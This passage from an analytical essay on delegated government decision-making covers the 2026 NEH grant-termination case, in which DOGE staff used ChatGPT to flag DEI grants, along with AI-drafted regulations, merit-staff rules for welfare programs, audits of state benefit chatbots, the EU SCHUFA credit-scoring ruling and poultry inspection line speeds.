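In an American case from 2026, an official signed a decision that had been made by other people, who took many of their reasons from a chatbot. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Congress gave the agency's chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must first take advice from a council of experts. In early April 2025, the holders of more than 1,400 grants, together worth over $100 million, received notices that their funding had ended. Each notice carried the name of Michael McDonald, the acting chairman.

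The grant holders and several scholarly associations sued. In her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, found that the real decision-makers were Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, who worked for DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team. Neither had experience in government or awarding grants.

The NEH's own staff had already rated grants from the Biden years by how closely they related to "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI) and a few other subjects that the new president had told agencies to stop funding. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unrelated. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters. He did not define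 DEI, and he admitted he was unsure what definition ChatGPT used. He and Cavanaugh never looked at the grant applications.

ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum because the museum planned an "inclusive" exhibition. It also answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion. Fox combined these answers with the staff's ratings in the lists he gave to McDonald.

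McDonald did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects with no DEI component should keep their money, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the notices, put McDonald's signature on them and sent them from an email account outside the NEH. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf". His name there can still mislead readers about who decided. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* describes McDonald as cancelling the grants himself, on information from subordinates.

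McMahon could examine the decision-making behind the signature because the government had given her an incomplete record. It first produced 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After she ordered it to produce the rest, it handed over about 3,700 more, and the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh under oath. In 2025, before this evidence emerged, she had ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE had exceeded its powers. A year later she decided the same claim in their favour. Since the 1941 *Morgan* decision, challengers have seldom been able to question the head of an agency about a decision. Without such evidence, this claim might well have failed.

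The government argued that ChatGPT, if anyone, had classified the grants by viewpoint, and that Fox had used it only to bring out context. McMahon answered that DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt, set the test and adopted the results. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and saw no distinction between ChatGPT and the government. Fox had called its answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. She compared the government's argument to a lawyer blaming software for invented citations in a brief the lawyer had filed.

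The court held the terminations unlawful on three grounds. They violated the First Amendment because DOGE chose which grants to end based on the views the grants seemed to express and their association with the previous administration. They violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because DOGE used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to make those choices. They were *ultra vires*, or beyond legal power, because Congress had given DOGE no authority over NEH grants. The court permanently barred the government from giving the terminations any effect.

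None of these holdings forbids officials from relying on AI. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application in full. The constitutional violations came from the criteria they applied, which would have been just as unlawful if they had drawn up the list by hand. McMahon remarked that nothing in the NEH's statute permitted DOGE's process, but she was describing the whole process, not only the use of ChatGPT.

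She also did not rule on the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to act on a rational basis and explain themselves. Recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear those claims, and the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds. So the case leaves open whether a properly appointed chairperson could ask ChatGPT a lawful question about each grant and sign whatever came back. The ruling does establish that an agency that adopts a chatbot's reasons has to answer for them as its own, but it comes from a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other judges.

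The judgment attributes 1,057 of the grant terminations to the DEI label, and DOGE's lists for these also drew on the NEH staff's ratings. ChatGPT was important, but it did not pick all the grants. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, overstates its role in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026), where he writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs wholesale as the basis for ending more than 1,400 grants.

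### Regulations drafted by AI

Regulations are likely to test what the NEH case left open, because an agency has to publish its reasons for a regulation and respond to significant public comments. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) discusses a report by the news organisation ProPublica that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model. Officials apparently thought that AI could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel said that getting a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He reportedly added that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones: "We want good enough." The department's regulations cover matters such as aircraft and pipeline safety. Ascher opposes the plan, but the officials' remarks about it do not show how carefully they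 would review an actual rule.

Bridget Dooling argues that officials must write their own reasons, which is an argument against such plans even if somebody checks the draft. She compares regulators to judges, who sometimes find that their first views of a case "don't write". She does not expect cabinet secretaries to write their own regulations, since a regulation is the work of the whole agency. Her view is close to the Carltona principle, except that she does not count AI as part of the agency.

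Agency staff choose the model, instruct it and correct what it writes, so a defender of the practice could say that the model is no more an outsider than a calculator is. The NEH ruling seems to support this, because it treats ChatGPT as the government's own instrument. But Dooling wants the duty to protect the thinking behind a text, and an agency can be responsible for a text that nobody there has thought through. Her argument is persuasive for the choices at the centre of a regulation, such as how much money a gain in safety is worth, but weaker for the many pages that summarise earlier rules or describe a market, where a careful reader can check a draft against its sources.

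Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, take a less absolute position. Courts have long allowed agencies to base regulations on mathematical models they can explain and defend. By the same logic, an agency that uses a language model should have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the output and why it trusts the results. Ascher and Lewis think an agency that rubber-stamps a draft would probably break the law. Their example is a DOGE proposal that allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated plan to repeal a regulation, and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

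They call their analysis provisional, and no court has yet accepted it. They also concede that agencies may never work this way. DOGE's former general counsel has written that lawyers and policy experts still need to do substantial work after the AI has finished, and the Environmental Protection Agency says people will supervise the software it plans to use to sort comments.

Officials already sign regulations that their staff have written, and the staff spend much of their time on research and routine text. The best case for these tools is that if software did more of that work, staff could spend longer on the difficult choices, and agencies might miss fewer of the deadlines that Congress sets. Ascher accepts much of this argument. He thinks language models could suit tasks such as reviewing research, setting out competing views, finding weaknesses in a proposal and even drafting legal and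 policy analysis, as long as accountable officials can meaningfully check the results. Dooling would not allow language models to draft such analysis.

If an agency's experts use the time they save on drafting to test the draft, the regulation may well be better than one they wrote in a hurry. But the Transportation Department's general counsel reportedly said that the department was "flooding the zone", which suggests that he wanted to use the time to produce more regulations. That would leave less time to check each one.

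A court would have trouble telling these two agencies apart. Each would submit a signed regulation with pages of reasons, and under the 1941 *Morgan* decision the judge would be reluctant to question the official about who had read them. Ascher therefore urges advocates to press the department, in court and in their comments on proposed rules, to disclose whether it has used AI. Without disclosure, challengers will need the kind of luck the NEH plaintiffs had when ChatGPT's answers turned up in Fox's spreadsheets.

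## When everything but the final decision is handed over

An official can think hard about a decision and still have little control over it, because other people did the work that came before. To decide a benefit claim, someone has to take the application, gather the facts, work out what they show (perhaps as a score), recommend an outcome and sign it off. In the welfare office, a contractor's call centre could take the claim and collect the bank statements, while software scored the claim and proposed a refusal. If the claimant explained her one-off payment on the phone and nobody wrote it down, even a caseworker who read the file carefully would not learn of her explanation.

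A rule that reserves only the sign-off for an official lets an agency hand over all the earlier steps. It also protects only people whose cases reach the sign-off. Someone who never applies because a helpline told her she does not qualify has no file for an official to review.

The American rules on merit staff, which cover unemployment insurance and food assistance, have tested such an arrangement for decades.

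### A rule against patronage

The Social Security Act of 1935, which set up the federal-state system of unemployment insurance, left hiring to the states. Ho and colleagues recount that reports soon emerged that payments were arriving weeks late and states were filling posts through political patronage. In January 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that "incompetent and politically dominated personnel" had done harm in some states, and later that year Congress required states to hire on merit. Few states were ready for this; as of 1936, only four required civil service hiring for unemployment insurance posts.

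Congress wanted capable staff who would keep their jobs after an election. It was targeting patronage, so it had little reason to specify which parts of the work merit staff had to do themselves. States soon wanted to know whether the rule covered everyone, including cafeteria workers.

The federal government eventually borrowed an answer from its policy on contractors. Under a budget office document called Circular A-76, first issued in 1966, agencies sort their activities into commercial ones, which should mostly go to private firms, and "inherently governmental" ones, which only public employees may do. An activity is inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest as to mandate performance by government personnel". This definition is nearly circular, and one commentator thought defining the term was harder than nailing Jell-O to a wall. Decisions that significantly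 affect someone's life, liberty or property usually qualify, but the circular adds that not every use of discretion does.

The Department of Labor tells states to use this test for unemployment insurance. Refusing benefits fits the test well enough, but the earlier steps are harder to classify. The 1983 version of the circular listed data processing, including programming and systems design, as commercial. That was reasonable when computers mostly stored records. But once a program applies the eligibility rules, the people who write it settle many claims in advance, and the circular steered that work towards contractors.

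### Texas and Indiana

Congress added a merit rule to food stamps, now called SNAP, in 1977. The statute covers staff who undertake "certification", which could mean the whole process of establishing that a household qualifies. Under the regulations, only merit staff may interview and certify applicants. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that runs SNAP, describes the reserved tasks as the interview and the "final decision on eligibility determination" in guidance such as *Merit Staff Questions and Answers Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*. Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation does not use the words "final decision". Under the agency's narrower reading, a state may hand over everything except the interview and the decision, and in the 2000s two states did so on a large scale.

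In 2005 Texas signed a five-year, $899 million contract with a group of companies led by the consulting firm Accenture. The companies' call centres would take applications for food stamps and other benefits. A pilot around Austin began in January 2006. Callers waited a long time, many of the contractors' staff lacked training, and applications went missing. The state halted the expansion within months and ended the contract in 2007. By then many experienced state workers had left, because the state had announced it would cut their jobs.

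In December 2006 Indiana gave a ten-year contract worth more than $1 billion to a group led by IBM. Call centres, a website and a central document office replaced much of the work of local caseworkers. Many applicants were refused for "failure to cooperate", which could simply mean that a document had been lost. The system had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties when Governor Mitch Daniels, who had championed it, cancelled the contract in October 2009. The economists Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer later used the uneven rollout to measure the system's effects, and found that SNAP enrolment was 15% lower a year after a county switched. In 2012 the Indiana Supreme Court held that the state's refusal notices violated due process because they did not adequately explain the refusals.

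The staffing arrangements were lawful. State employees still interviewed applicants and decided their claims, so such projects needed no federal waiver, as the Food and Nutrition Service's *Federal Support for Enrollment and Application Processing Costs* (2010) acknowledges. That guidance, which followed a warning letter to the states in November 2009, does not name Texas or Indiana, but its description of "the two largest projects" fits them. Approvals were often badly late, and federal reviewers had found that contractors and state workers asked households the same questions, that offices delayed or lost records as they passed them on, and that some private staff did not know the programme's rules.

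The service could not change the statute, so it put a condition on its funding. It normally reimbursed half of what states spent on running SNAP. From January 2010, a state needed prior approval to claim that money for outside staff who did discretionary intake work or dealt directly with applicants. A state that signed a $5 million contract without approval could lose $2.5 million in reimbursement. The requirement even covered outside staff who judged whether a data broker's records were good enough to verify a household's circumstances. The condition therefore limited the outsourcing of earlier steps, which the "final decision" reading had allowed.

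Texas and Indiana changed several things at once, including who did the work, where they did it and what software they used. Their failures are strong evidence against rushing to split the work on a claim between distant offices, but they do not show how much of the damage came from using staff outside the civil service.

Software can cause some of the same problems. In 2021 Connecticut introduced a program that reviewed SNAP renewals and prepared each case for a state worker, and the average time to a decision went up. Officials thought workers were repeating the program's work because poor training had left them distrustful of it. This duplication resembles what federal reviewers saw with contractors, though a state could reduce it by training its workers better. Records are less likely to be lost between offices when the program works inside the state's own system.

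### How the rule loosened

In March 2020, Congress openly relaxed the merit requirement in unemployment insurance for temporary measures, such as taking on short-term staff and rehiring retirees without a competition. The waiver originally ran to the end of 2020 and, after two extensions, expired in September 2021. During the pandemic, California used more than 500 people from the consulting firm Deloitte in its call centres.

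The Food and Nutrition Service started earlier with SNAP and moved more gradually. In 2017 it let call-centre staff outside the merit system tell people the status of their cases, and in 2020 it let them do more with its approval. Its *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program—Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (March 2024) set out the resulting policy without changing it.

| What the state needs | Examples of tasks for staff outside the merit system |
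|---|---|
| To notify the service | Scanning documents; matching data without contacting the household; giving out a case's status or the reason for a refusal |
| To notify the service and get its approval | Screening people for likely eligibility; helping them apply; pursuing missing documents; collecting reported changes |
| Not allowed | Interviewing; determining eligibility; handling appeals; acting on changes that could affect benefits |

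This leaves most of the intake and much of the fact-gathering open to contractors. With approval, a contractor may join a call with a household and its landlord to find out the rent, but may not enter the figure in any field that affects the benefit. A merit employee has to enter it, and will usually have no reason to call the landlord again. The 2024 guidance still warns of the earlier failures, but adds that outside staff can work successfully if states plan and supervise carefully.

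In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets the merit standards that SNAP relies on, advised that state and local agencies may choose their own staffing methods where no other law or regulation requires a particular one. SNAP's statute does contain such a requirement, so the advice does not obviously apply to SNAP. In *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP): Merit Personnel and Waivers* (14 May 2026), the Food and Nutrition Service told states that it was still working out how the advice and the statute fit together. Meanwhile, it invited them to propose demonstration projects that would use non-merit staff for certification itself.

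The service already had the power to approve such projects in 2010, when it told states that they could ask to use private staff this way, but that "the case for such a demonstration would be difficult to make". It also wanted any project with community groups to add to the state's own work and include a proper evaluation. The 2026 memo encourages applications and does not repeat those conditions. Although Congress did not change the merit requirement between the two documents, a state that wants to outsource certification now has a much better chance of getting permission.

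States also have more reason to ask. A 2025 law raises their share of SNAP's administrative costs from 50% to 75% in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Democrats offer farm bill amendments to roll back SNAP changes* (2026). A state that saves a dollar on caseworkers now keeps 75 cents of it. The change also weakens the 2010 funding condition, because the federal share falls to 25% and a state with an unapproved $5 million contract stands to lose $1.25 million, half as much as before.

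The same law pushes states to make fewer payment errors. From October 2027, most states with payment error rates above 6% must pay part of the cost of benefits. States still face no penalty for wrongful refusals, even if a contractor or a computer program makes too many of them.

Congress often changes SNAP through the farm bill, a large package it renews every few years. The House passed a new one on 30 April 2026, according to Farm and Dairy's *Farm bill gains momentum* (2026). The Senate's version failed in committee by one vote in August, and Iowa Public Radio's *Farm Bill proposal fails in U.S. Senate ag committee* (2026) attributes the defeat to a dispute over when states must start sharing benefit costs. As of mid-August, the committee planned to vote again in September, according to AgriNews' *SNAP issue stalls Senate Ag Committee farm bill* (2026). Unless Congress passes a bill that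 changes the merit requirement, states need the service's permission to depart from it.

### Whether software may do the reserved work

For unemployment insurance, the Department of Labor has been more precise about which tasks it reserves. In a letter of January 2021, it listed four that only merit staff may perform:

- advising claimants about their eligibility in their own circumstances;
- analysing facts in order to determine eligibility or an employer's tax;
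- making the determination;
- directly supervising the people who do these things.

It also barred states from using automated systems to determine fraud or overpayments, probably because of Michigan's system, which had wrongly accused tens of thousands of people. Staff outside the merit system may enter data where no discretion is involved, record answers to questionnaires and write software.

This list covers much more than the sign-off. Read literally, it prohibits a chatbot that tells someone she is eligible and a program that analyses her claim for a caseworker. A state could break the rule in the letter while following the department's own 2012 handbook. In the handbook, the department accepted that some states let a system use a claimant's own answers to settle limited issues, such as whether the claimant was available for work. No official had to take part if the facts "lead to only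 one conclusion".

The SNAP statute has a different gap. It restricts "personnel", and Ho and colleagues suggest that a state could argue that software is not personnel and so is exempt. But it is at least as natural to read a rule that only merit employees may certify a household as excluding software. Congress wrote the rule in 1977 to keep out improperly hired people, and its wording does not settle whether software may certify households.

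Ho and colleagues argue that, because of this uncertainty, when claims surge states must either miss the federal deadlines for paying benefits or use software and risk violating the staffing rules. Many chose software during the pandemic.

Wisconsin's unemployment agency hired more than 1,300 people and still had a large backlog. It worked with Google to train a model on past claims. When a question about eligibility had put a payment on hold, the model estimated how likely staff were to approve the payment. The agency then either lifted the hold automatically or passed it to a person, and officials said they refused nobody because of the model. Between December 2020 and June 2021, the agency removed about 169,000 holds this way. State auditors found it unclear whether this process met the merit requirement and recommended asking the Department of Labor for written assurance. They also reported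 projected error rates from 5.5% to 26.8%, depending on the week.

Wisconsin kept people handling refusals, where a mistake does most harm to a claimant. This division of work is sensible, but it doesn't fit the department's list, which reserves analysing the facts for people whether the claim is approved or refused. Nevada has gone further and contracted for a Google tool that reads the transcripts and evidence from appeal hearings and recommends a decision. Officials there say that a person reviews every recommendation.

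States face this dilemma in emergencies, but they also face it in ordinary years for reasons of their own making. Alaska met SNAP's 30-day deadline for only 39% of applications in 2023, when officials said they had 142 people processing claims and needed nearly 200. A gap of that size is partly a result of the state's budget choices, and a legislature that declines to fund the posts can't reasonably blame the merit rule for all of the delay.

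### What state chatbots tell claimants

Chatbots answer questions at the start of a claim, and nobody had independently checked most of them. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on state websites in 26 states. They asked each one how to file for unemployment insurance, what documents a claimant needs, and whether someone who quits for health reasons is eligible. They counted an answer as helpful if it addressed the question or linked to a page that did.

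Fourteen chatbots gave a helpful answer about filing, eight about documents and six about quitting. Most of them matched typed questions to fixed replies. New York's chatbot, which had won an award for innovation, could not answer any of the three questions. New Jersey's answered the question about documents with a notice that pandemic benefits had ended, which a claimant could take to mean there was nothing to apply for.

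Five states' chatbots appeared to use generative AI, which composes a new answer to each question. The researchers gave these chatbots eleven harder questions, some with details of an imaginary claimant's earnings. Indiana's answered ten correctly, Florida's and Mississippi's nine each, Michigan's six and South Dakota's three. The chatbots did well on questions about reasons for leaving a job and badly on those involving arithmetic or dates. For example, Florida's gave the right formula for the earnings test but then concluded that $7,000 was less than $4,500.

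The audit used few questions and did not put them to the states' phone staff, so it cannot show whether claimants would do better by calling. Staff on those lines are often the newest in the agency, and a 2021 study found that fewer than 40% of calls to unemployment agencies reached a person. A chatbot that answers nine of eleven hard questions may well be an improvement on the phone lines.

A chatbot that leaves the final decision to an official is still probably doing work reserved for humans. The generative chatbots almost always gave personal answers to questions about eligibility, for example that the user did not meet the earnings requirement. Ho and colleagues think the states using them have likely gone beyond what the Department of Labor allows. Claimants also have little protection if the answer is wrong, because American courts generally do not hold the government to mistaken advice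 from its employees, and would probably treat a chatbot the same way. The researchers want agencies to test such tools against human staff before using them, and argue that the law already requires evaluation.

### The case for keeping merit staff

Public-sector unions, such as the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, and advocates for low-income households want to keep the rule. They argue that a civil servant gains nothing from refusing a claim, whereas a contractor may earn more by closing cases quickly. Employees can also object to unlawful instructions if a new governor cannot easily dismiss them, which was much of the reason for the rule in 1939. Someone who has spoken directly with the claimant may also notice facts missing from the file.

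Unions have members' jobs to protect, so their claims about quality need some independent support. The federal reviews of 2009 and 2010 provide it, at least for the large contracts of that period. Texas also showed that the change may be hard to reverse, since the workers who knew the old system had started to leave before the new one failed.

Ho and colleagues reply that merit hiring does not guarantee good decisions, and the high rate of improper SNAP refusals supports their point. They also think a rule that requires merit staff only for the final decision uses them poorly. An employee who checks a finished recommendation cannot easily see how the software reached it, and may come to approve whatever it proposes. They would rather have merit staff help design and test the software, monitor its results, and handle difficult cases and appeals.

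Their proposal would put expertise where more of the decision takes place. But the 1939 rule also protected officials from political pressure, and the few people who control a system's settings may work for a contractor and lack that protection. Merit staff who monitor the system would therefore need the power to stop a change that a politician had unlawfully ordered.

### When a score counts as the decision

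European judges have approached the same problem differently, by asking how much the earlier steps determine the final decision. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates consumers' credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

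If that argument had succeeded, Article 22 of the GDPR would have had little effect on credit scoring. SCHUFA could have said it had decided nothing. A lender could have said its decision was not based "solely" on automated processing if an employee had approved it, and the lender could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

In December 2023, in Case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that lenders refuse almost every applicant with a low score. The judges were concerned that a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

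Baum and Laux treat the legal status of a score as a separate question from the causal structure they describe. For example, an employee who must approve every refusal is a gate in that structure, but under the ruling the score can still count as the decision if she almost always follows it.

A company that supplies decisive scores can therefore no longer avoid Article 22 by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The ruling concerned contracts, but its reasoning seems to apply to a welfare office that buys risk scores from a contractor and refuses nearly everyone who scores badly. The office would then normally need a law that authorises the scoring. The judgment does not ban scoring, and the Court left the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception.

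The Court did not set a threshold for "strongly". The ruling probably covers an office whose caseworkers depart from the score in one case out of a hundred, but it might not cover one where they do so in one case out of five. A claimant would also struggle to prove how often caseworkers depart from the score, since the office holds the records. It is less clear how the ruling applies when one agency both calculates the score and makes the decision, because the Court was partly concerned that when two organisations are involved, neither would be held responsible.

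The ruling also does little to help with intake and fact-gathering. A contractor that loses a claimant's payslip has not produced a score that a court could treat as the decision.

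## When the time for each decision shrinks

An agency that has handed over the earlier steps of a decision can also cut the time an official has for the last step. Both have happened in American poultry plants. The law requires a government inspector to inspect every bird, and inspectors still do, but on the fastest lines one inspector sees almost three birds a second.

The rule comes from two statutes. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, passed in 1907, requires inspectors appointed by the Secretary of Agriculture to examine the carcasses of all livestock slaughtered for food. The Poultry Products Inspection Act requires "post mortem inspection of the carcass of each bird processed" and defines an inspector as a government employee, so a meat company may not decide for itself whether a carcass is fit to sell.

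### An inspection that misses bacteria

For decades, inspectors stood at fixed points along the slaughter line and used sight, touch and smell to find tumours, inflammation, parasites and other signs of disease. By the mid-1990s the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which employs the inspectors, wanted to change this. Judge Randolph gives the agency's reasons in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Glickman* (2000). Nobody can see, feel or smell salmonella or E. coli on a carcass, and plants had little incentive to remove bad carcasses before a federal inspector looked at them.

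GAO's *Weaknesses in Meat and Poultry Inspection Pilot Should Be Addressed Before Implementation* (2001) reports that about 3,400 inspectors worked in 1,300 slaughter plants, and it attributes most foodborne illness to bacteria in meat and poultry. GAO and the National Academy of Sciences had both urged the Food Safety and Inspection Service to concentrate on preventing the most serious risks.

In 1996 FSIS made plants responsible for identifying and controlling the steps where contamination was likely. It then designed a pilot extending this approach to the slaughter line. Plant employees would examine each carcass and remove the bad ones. Federal inspectors would leave their fixed posts. On each line, one inspector would watch the employees while another checked samples of the carcasses they had passed.

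### Umpires and pitchers

A group of inspectors, their union and the Community Nutrition Institute sued to stop the pilot. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in June 2000.

The government admitted that "inspection" had always meant examining a carcass with the senses. But it argued that the statutes did not define the word, so a federal employee could also inspect a carcass by watching a plant employee examine it. It added that the federal employee would in any case observe every passing carcass.

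Randolph, writing for the court, replied that one might as well say that "umpires are pitchers because they carefully watch others throw baseballs". Without a statutory definition, "inspection" keeps its ordinary meaning, which involves more than observing. A foreman can observe widgets on an assembly line without inspecting any of them. Federal employees in the pilot were "inspecting people not carcasses", but the statutes require close attention and a critical appraisal, and they leave it to government inspectors to determine whether a product is adulterated.

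The statutes would have required a federal inspector to inspect each carcass even if FSIS had proved that its pilot halved food poisoning. The court did not ask which system would produce safer chicken.

### One inspector at the end of the line

In September 2000 FSIS put at least one inspector back at a fixed place on every line. In chicken plants this inspector stands at the end of the line, just before the chiller, and looks at each carcass left after plant employees have removed those they consider unfit. During the pilot, a second inspector moved around the line and closely examined 80 carcasses per shift. A line running at 91 birds a minute handles more than 43,000 in a shift, so the second inspector examined about one in 540. According to Food Online's *Court Rules New Government Carcass Inspection Program Legal*, all the federal inspectors could slow or stop the line.

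The union still objected because company employees continued to do most of the sorting. In *American Fed'n of Gov't Employees v. Veneman* (2002), a D.C. Circuit panel that again included Randolph upheld the new design because federal inspectors would personally examine each carcass leaving the line. The union's *Court Okays Pilot Food Inspection Model for Now* stresses the court's warning that judges might view permanent regulations differently.

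FSIS kept most of what it had wanted. GAO found that the pilot plants needed 202 inspectors on the slaughter floor instead of 259, although other changes explained part of the reduction at three plants.

### From two seconds to a third of a second

After the pilot, FSIS created a permanent version, the New Poultry Inspection System, in *Modernization of Poultry Slaughter Inspection* (2014). Plants can join it or stay with an older system. Inspector Charles Painter and the union challenged the new system in 2015 in a case before Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, but the system remains in force.

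FSIS first proposed a limit of 175 birds a minute, the top speed in the pilot. After public comments it settled on 140, with waivers that let the 20 chicken plants from the pilot continue at up to 175. In 2017 the National Chicken Council, the industry's trade association, asked for waivers that would let plants run as fast as they could while keeping the process under control. FSIS refused, but in 2018 it extended the 175 limit to other plants with good records. By 2024, plants with waivers were producing a third of the country's young chickens. FSIS may waive its regulations only for "limited periods", to allow experiments, but plants have been running under line-speed waivers since 2014.

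In February 2026 the agency proposed a limit of 175 for every chicken plant in the new system. Its notice, *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments* (2026), estimates the net benefit at $96 million to $225 million a year. The proposal was still pending in May 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Line speeds at poultry plants could surge under Trump, spurring safety concern* (2026), and no final rule appears to have followed by early December. The existing waivers last until the rulemaking ends.

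The table shows the average time an inspector has for each bird, assuming that inspectors on the same line share the birds equally.

| System | Birds per minute | Inspectors at fixed posts | Seconds per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional line, as GAO described it in 2001 | 91 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Fastest of the older systems | 140 | 4 | 1.7 |
| New system, 2014 limit | 140 | 1 | 0.43 |
| New system, waivers and 2026 proposal | 175 | 1 | 0.34 |

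Most of the reduction in inspection time came when FSIS took inspectors off the line. A plant that moved from the fastest older system to the new one could keep running at 140 birds a minute while the inspection time for each bird fell by three-quarters. The dispute in 2026 is about a smaller cut. Going from 140 to 175 birds a minute removes a fifth of the remaining time, and the number of inspectors stays at one.

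FSIS argues that the inspector's job has also become smaller. Under the older systems, an inspector examines the outside, inside and organs of each bird and tells employees what to trim. In the new system, employees sort, trim and wash the birds first, so more of them should pass. This is a fair reply, and it means the figures in the table cover different amounts of work per bird. But the federal check is most valuable when employees have sorted badly, and the inspector has no extra time then. At 175 birds a minute, an inspector who studies a doubtful carcass for two seconds has to let about five others go by or slow the line.

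### Whether the chicken is as safe

The pilot could not settle this question. GAO pointed out that FSIS had used volunteers and had no control group. Only 11 chicken plants, about 6% of the national total, had provided data from both before and after the change. Most plants had also installed new washes or other equipment in the meantime, so nobody could tell whether the new inspection system or the equipment had caused any improvement. The tests for bacteria covered about six weeks at each plant, which was too short to account for seasonal differences.

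An independent contractor measured the plants against seven standards for visible defects. Most plants met at least four, but none met all seven, and most failed the zero-tolerance standard for faecal contamination. FSIS's own inspectors recorded better results, with seven of ten plants meeting six of the standards.

But the same plants had also failed the faecal standard under traditional inspection. Before the change, the contractor's veterinarians examined about 2,000 carcasses that federal inspectors had already passed at each of 16 plants. At the plant ranked twelfth, 1.5% of these carcasses had faecal contamination. Inspectors with two seconds for each bird were missing contamination too, and they could not have found the salmonella however long they looked.

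More than half of the inspectors and veterinarians GAO surveyed at the pilot plants thought the new system was at least as safe as the old one, even though the inspectors' union had sued to stop it. Most of these inspectors had been promoted under the pilot, which may have influenced their answers. They also had a practical reason for their view, since inspectors who no longer had to stand in one place could check the rest of the line more thoroughly.

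To support the higher speed, FSIS relies mainly on a peer-reviewed study it commissioned, which used 2018 and 2019 data from 97 plants. The plants with waivers did not have significantly more salmonella or more recorded violations of food safety rules than the slower plants. This is better evidence than the pilot's, but a plant needed good salmonella results and a clean recent record to get a waiver, so the study compared selected plants with the rest. Several of the faster plants also ran at 140 to 160 birds a minute, below the limit FSIS now proposes for all plants.

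Salmonella tests measure how well a plant keeps bacteria off its birds, not whether the inspector at the end of the line would notice a diseased bird in a third of a second. FSIS says its experience in the pilot showed inspectors could work effectively at 175 birds a minute, and it also checks samples of ten birds for visible contamination and signs of blood poisoning. A more direct test would send carcasses with known defects past inspectors at both speeds and count how many they caught.

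The evidence on workers is also in dispute. A study for the department, finished in January 2025, found no link between the speed of the line where machines gut the birds and the risk of muscle and joint disorders. The risk rose with the number of pieces each worker handled per minute, and faster plants had kept that number down partly by using more staff. FSIS concludes that slower lines would not prevent injuries, and adds that it has no legal power to regulate the safety of plant workers. But the study also found 81% of workers at high risk, and The New Republic's *New Trump Rules Will Make Meat Processing a Lot Deadlier* reports that the study's two lead scientists told the department their results did not support the proposal. They want plants to reduce the existing risk before faster lines are allowed. The study's finding on line speed depends on how plants staff their lines, and the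 proposed rule does not require them to add staff.

### The power to slow the line

In response to critics, a department spokesperson told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that inspectors can still slow or stop a line if a plant does not maintain food safety or control of its process. The proposal would write a version of this power into the regulation. The inspector in charge of a plant could reduce line speed if the inspector judged that the plant had lost control of its process or that there was too little time to inspect each carcass properly.

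The inspector in charge can slow the line, sometimes for reasons that do not depend on what an inspector can see in a third of a second. For example, FSIS says the inspector in charge would do so after repeated positive tests for salmonella. This power protects less well against hurried inspection, because an inspector who is looking too quickly may not know what she has missed.

The proposal also shifts the burden of acting from the plant to the inspector. To get a waiver, a plant had to spend at least a year in the new system and meet conditions on salmonella and enforcement. FSIS would drop these conditions because inspectors can slow any plant that performs badly. In Baum and Laux's terms, approval to run faster was a gate, while the inspector's power to slow a plant is a switch. An inspector who uses it costs the company money and may have to defend her judgment to her superiors. She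 may also have less support, since the department has fewer staff to inspect plants than before, according to The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds*.

FSIS wants to go further with pigs. In 2019 it removed the limit of 1,106 pigs an hour for plants in a new inspection system, but a federal court restored it in 2021 because the agency had ignored comments about worker safety. Six large plants later received permission to run at up to 1,450 an hour on trial, according to DTN's *USDA Proposes New Line Speeds Rule* (2026). The companion proposal, *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026), would remove the limit again and let each plant set its own speed unless an inspector intervened.

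### What a court can enforce

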